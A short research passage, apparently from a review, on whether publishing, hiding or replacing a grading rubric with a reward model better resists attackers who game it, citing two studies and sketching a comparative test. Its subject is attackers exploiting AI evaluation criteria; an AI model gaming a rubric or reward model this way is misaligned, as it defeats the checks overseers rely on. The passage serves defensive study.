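No study here directly compares the three forms of protection. Roy and colleagues' attacker could read every rubric, so their results don't show how much hiding the text would have helped. Ghalme and colleagues compared hidden and published rules, but they used simulated borrowers and a simple formula. A direct test would give attackers the same number of tries against a published rubric, the same rubric kept secret, and an equally accurate reward model. It would then let developers repair all three over several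 rounds.
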